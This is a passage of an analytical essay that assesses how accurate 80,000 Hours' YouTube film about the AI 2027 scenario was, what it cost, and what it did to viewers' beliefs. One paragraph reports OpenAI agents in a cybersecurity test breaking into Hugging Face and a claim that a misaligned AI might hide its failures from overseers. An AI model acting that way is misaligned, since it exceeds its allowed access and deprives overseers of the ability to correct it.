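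The story has been most accurate about coding. AI agents arrived in 2025 as Floyd describes, and the AI Futures Project calls the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", "very on-point". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. It is less clear whether AI is speeding up AI research by 50%, as Agent-1 does in the story. Kokotajlo thinks AI now doubles programmers' speed. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold gain in an internal survey, while METR measured a gain of 4% to 20% in a study that it thought underestimated the gain. These figures all measure coding, which is only part of research.

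The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. In the video, China's leader starts nationalising AI research by the middle of 2026, and AI 2027's authors concede that this doesn't seem to have happened. They were about right that China's models would trail by six months, as the measured gap is about seven. They think their biggest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they suspect it was a poor measure.

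In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team starts worrying in January 2027 that its AI could hack into other servers. In reality, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, six months earlier, in July 2026. The incident came up in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, as an example of a failure that OpenAI could learn from. Kokotajlo answered that a smart, misaligned AI might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them.

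## Did the video change what viewers believe or do?

The video probably changed some viewers' minds, but nobody knows how many. 80,000 Hours knows how long people watched, what that cost, and how many of them subscribed or liked the video. It hasn't published anything on what viewers believed before and after watching, and nobody else seems to have run a trial with the video.

By late December 2025, people had spent about 1.4 million hours watching the video, according to Messinger. That is about 9.4 minutes for each of its 8.9 million views, which roughly fits her figure of 29% for the average share watched. The video also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views. It had 363,413 likes and about 10,000 dislikes, so 97.3% of ratings were positive. But likes came to only 4% of views, and we can't tell from a like whether the viewer already worried about AI or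 had just started to.

Messinger put the total cost at about $160,000, including $50,000 in direct costs and about 450 hours of staff time. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) had earlier estimated $126,000 in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, using figures from Floyd. Nearly all of the difference is in the value of staff time.

At the higher total, an hour of watching cost about $0.11. To compare this with 80,000 Hours' other programmes, Messinger had to guess how an hour of watching compares with an hour of reading the organisation's website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it most wants to reach and are probably less engaged than readers, but more of them would never have found 80,000 Hours without the film. She thinks an hour of watching could reasonably be valued at between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour of reading. On those estimates, the viewing time was equivalent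 to between 4,700 hours of reading, at $34 an hour, and 467,000 hours, at $0.34 an hour.

Messinger says even the worst case is towards the cheap end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That is a decent reason to make more films, but it isn't evidence that this one changed anyone's mind. Such a wide range shows how little anyone knows about the video's effect on viewers.

Messinger acknowledged that "we don't have good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". The team also wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but wasn't sure what. A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators asked what the team was evaluating for. Messinger replied in January 2026 that it hadn't yet worked out an end metric. She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have an answer in the next quarter or two.

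The March 2026 post about the channel's third film doesn't say whether the first film changed what viewers believe or do. 80,000 Hours writes that it could have made the next steps clearer in the past and tried harder this time. It also built a new landing page for people who want more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. These changes may help later viewers, but they aren't evidence of the first film's effect. Nobody asked its millions of viewers what they thought beforehand, so a survey now would have to rely on their memories.

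### Counting minutes

Abramovitch and Chen tried to go further than cost per hour. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety videos among other things, and his introduction to the analysis explains that he wanted better estimates of what that money achieves. The two of them hoped to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, which is to let donors compare projects in a common unit. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

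Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total minutes watched, and the other three are judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or talent counts for more. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
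- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well a minute of the video gets across something important. The standard is an average video by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to cover AI safety. If two minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video scores 0.5.
- Qm is how far the message matches what the person doing the scoring wants viewers to hear. It runs from 1 for exactly the right message to −1 for its opposite.

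The film's 1.4 million hours are 84 million minutes, or 525 for every dollar of the $160,000. If someone rates the audience 4, the fidelity 0.5 and the message 1, the adjusted figure is 1,050 per dollar. Someone who agrees about the audience and the fidelity but would much rather viewers heard a different message might rate the message 0.25, which lowers the figure to about 260. Anyone who thinks the film does harm gets a negative figure. The formula is useful for making these disagreements visible, but it can't settle them.

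Before any adjustment, the film was a cheap way to get attention. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that a dollar buys about eight minutes of viewing through YouTube promotion or a Super Bowl advertisement, and ten minutes if spent on paying people the average global wage to watch. The film got more than 50 times as much per dollar. This surprised Chen, who would have expected many cheap videos to do better than one that cost over $100,000.

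Michael Dickens, a commenter on the analysis, thought this result might come from the choice of unit. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, so counting minutes would overstate the value of long videos. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, AI in Context came second, behind a TikTok account. It came first when he used the geometric mean of the two measures. So the film reached people cheaply by all of these measures, although they all depend on one successful video. Messinger warned readers to expect the next video to do worse.

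Jeff Kaufman had a similar objection. He would rather 100 million people watched a two-minute introduction than four million watched an hour, even though the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure which he would choose, but thought the value of watching grows almost in proportion to the time spent. In his reply to Dickens, he asked when Dickens had ever taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less. It's a good question, but it also weakens the case for viewer-minutes as a unit, because in asking it he treats action as the goal and minutes as only a stand-in. Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many cases of malaria the nets prevent.

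### Counting actions

Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, supported this point with an example. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video asking viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool built by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from 80,000 views or fewer, at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and a much bigger channel, Rational Animations, had about 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Trazzi put the difference down to how relentlessly the first video asked viewers to email. Emailing was its whole subject, whereas other videos talk about AI risk in general and leave a link below the video.

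As with the others, the 80,000 Hours film's emailing tool appears only in the description. At Siliconversations' rate, the film would have produced over 220,000 emails. That rate was unlikely, because people who follow a small channel about AI are probably keener than people who find a film through YouTube's recommendations. Even a hundredth of that rate would have produced more emails than Siliconversations got, but 80,000 Hours hasn't said how many there were.

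Trazzi wasn't a neutral critic, since Abramovitch had given his channels very low quality scores, and Trazzi said the figures for his short videos were wrong by a factor of ten. His argument doesn't depend on that dispute, but he later pointed out a weakness in it. Emails are easy to count, while a change of career can take years and may begin with a video that had no call to action. He suggested treating different kinds of video as stages in a longer process and comparing each only with others at the same stage. He himself had heard a podcast about AI 2027, read the scenario in full and watched one film about it before he watched the 80,000 Hours video, which made the story more concrete. If his experience is typical, the result can't be credited to any single video.

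Some evidence suggests that videos can lead people to work in AI safety. When Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, they all mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch was asking people who already followed the subject, so their answers don't show how often this happens. He also thinks a major career change often takes one to three years of engagement. By that estimate, most of any effect the 2025 video had on careers would only be starting to show in late 2026.

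The positive stories in Messinger's retrospective suggest that people in the field find the film useful and that it reached some influential viewers, but none describes a person who thought or did something different after watching. Two people in a chat group at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, said the film was the one thing they would recommend to a friend. Someone who interviews important people said that AI 2027 was the one thing that had cut through. The musician Jacob Collier's channel subscribed.

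### What experiments suggest

The closest thing to a measurement of changed minds comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has spent four years informing the public about existential risks. In a comment on the YouTube analysis, its founder said the group surveys people to measure how many change their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing a given piece of media. On average, 22% did, and the change persisted. Most of the group's work is in newspapers and magazines, but it has also tested a few YouTube videos.

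The 22% figure is a reason to think that media coverage can shift opinion on this subject, but it is a poor guide to how much this film did. Applying that rate to the film would mean it persuaded nearly two million people. However, survey participants presumably read or watch what they are given, while the average view of the film stopped after about ten minutes. Some people also watched more than once, and many must have been worried already.

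Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. A half-hour video is much more exposure than a headline, so it could have a larger effect in either direction. Still, critics who expect the video to crowd out other concerns would need some evidence that it works differently from headlines.

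The video format may have mattered less for persuasion than one might think. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as short videos or as detailed transcripts. Video made people more likely to believe that an event had happened, but its advantage in changing attitudes and intentions was much smaller. The clips were short and political, and participants could not choose the format, as people can outside an experiment. The film had several times as many views as the AI 2027 website had early visitors. If the film persuaded more people than the text did, its larger audience is the most likely reason.

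Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, suggested a way to measure the video's effect directly. At the start and end of his AI workshops, he asks participants how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans, rather than to the internet or the industrial revolution, rises from about 10% to about 40%. He is reporting on his own product, his audiences have included people at Cambridge and the UK Cabinet Office, and they answer immediately afterwards. But his question is close to the film's opening claim, and the method would suit the film well. Floyd already asks viewers to pause and decide how they would vote on the committee, and an interactive version could have recorded their answers.

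Films about other causes offer little reassurance so far. The commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators told Messinger that many animal advocates and some funders want more documentaries based on personal experience or intuition, but lack clear evidence that documentaries are a cost-effective way to help animals.

### Dread and dismissal

The film may also have put some people off. Messinger lists four complaints from YouTube commenters: that it was alarmist, was too speculative, framed events as a contest between the United States and China, and overstated what AI can do. Some who made the last complaint said that language models are only "prediction tools" and can't reach superintelligence. She doesn't say how common each complaint was, but 97.3% of ratings were positive, so the complaints probably came from a small minority. The complaint about alarmism may also be more a reaction to the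 subject than to this film, because viewers made it about the channel's film on Grok too, which doesn't tell a story of human extinction.

Ratings, however, underrepresent people who dismiss a video in the first minute, since they rarely stay to rate it. The EA Forum commenter's account of acquaintances who wrote the channel off as more AI hype and doom therefore deserves some weight. They were only a few people, and we don't know what they thought of AI beforehand. But someone showed them the film, so they may be closer to the general public than viewers who chose to click. The commenter remembered reacting to 80,000 Hours in much the same way at first, long before learning anything about effective altruism, which suggests that a first dismissal needn't be permanent.

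Another commenter liked the film but was left feeling "oh gosh, there's nothing I can do". They thought the effect would be worse for YouTube's younger audience, since many students won't graduate until after 2027, and compared the message to environmentalists' warnings that everyone will die by 2030. They asked for later videos to include practical steps. One comment doesn't show how common this dread was, and Floyd's manner helped the viewer who had been avoiding AI 2027. But the film does frighten people without giving them much to do, a gap that 80,000 Hours acknowledged in March 2026, and this upsets viewers while achieving little.

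### Where the film sent people

The clearest practical step offered to viewers was a career change, which led to the dispute over the job board. The academic who objected to the AI company jobs near the top of the list had followed a prominent link to careers and then to jobs. 80,000 Hours also has an article on whether to work at such companies, but he found the link to it much less obvious. He suggested directing people to the article first, or giving them a short questionnaire like the ones investors fill in before buying risky assets.

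The psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further, saying the job board carried dozens of jobs at AI companies, including work on making AI more capable, lobbying and "propaganda". Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied on the EA Forum that it excludes capabilities work at the leading companies, and asked Miller which jobs he meant. Barnes added that 80,000 Hours wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a well-meaning person would do less damage in it, or a job where a person could do good only by doing it badly. He said it might list a job where the average recruit would make things worse but a user of the board would make them better, though he couldn't think of an example.

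Miller then argued that all this assumes superintelligent AI can be aligned. If it can't, he said, safety research at these companies only makes them look respectable while they build something lethal. Barnes's policy doesn't address that objection, and a job board probably couldn't. The academic's narrower criticism is easier to act on. His observation is compatible with Barnes's policy, because even if the jobs at the top of the list were all safety jobs, a newcomer would still have learned from it that the natural response to the film was to join one of the companies it warns about.

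The policy also seems to have changed over time. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, another staff member, wrote that working at a leading AI company, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. In an earlier argument about OpenAI, Barnes said he had lost confidence that the company would put existential safety first, but that listing a job doesn't amount to endorsing the employer. Several critics replied that most readers would take it as an endorsement anyway. 80,000 Hours then reworded its note on OpenAI to say that it recommends specific positions there and not necessarily others. Regular users may appreciate the distinction, but someone who discovered the organisation through a YouTube recommendation for its film is much less likely to notice it.

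How much any of this mattered depends on how many viewers reached the board. The academic expected tens of thousands, assuming that 1% of viewers would consider changing career. One per cent of 8.9 million views is 89,000, but the 1% was his guess, and 80,000 Hours hasn't published the number of clicks, applications or hires.

Many of those who applied would have been disappointed. In a separate discussion about careers, Barnes said that applicants with great credentials often lack the skills and background employers want, and that a field can need more people but lack the managers to take them on. One critic compared this to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out of filling after the first 50 customers.
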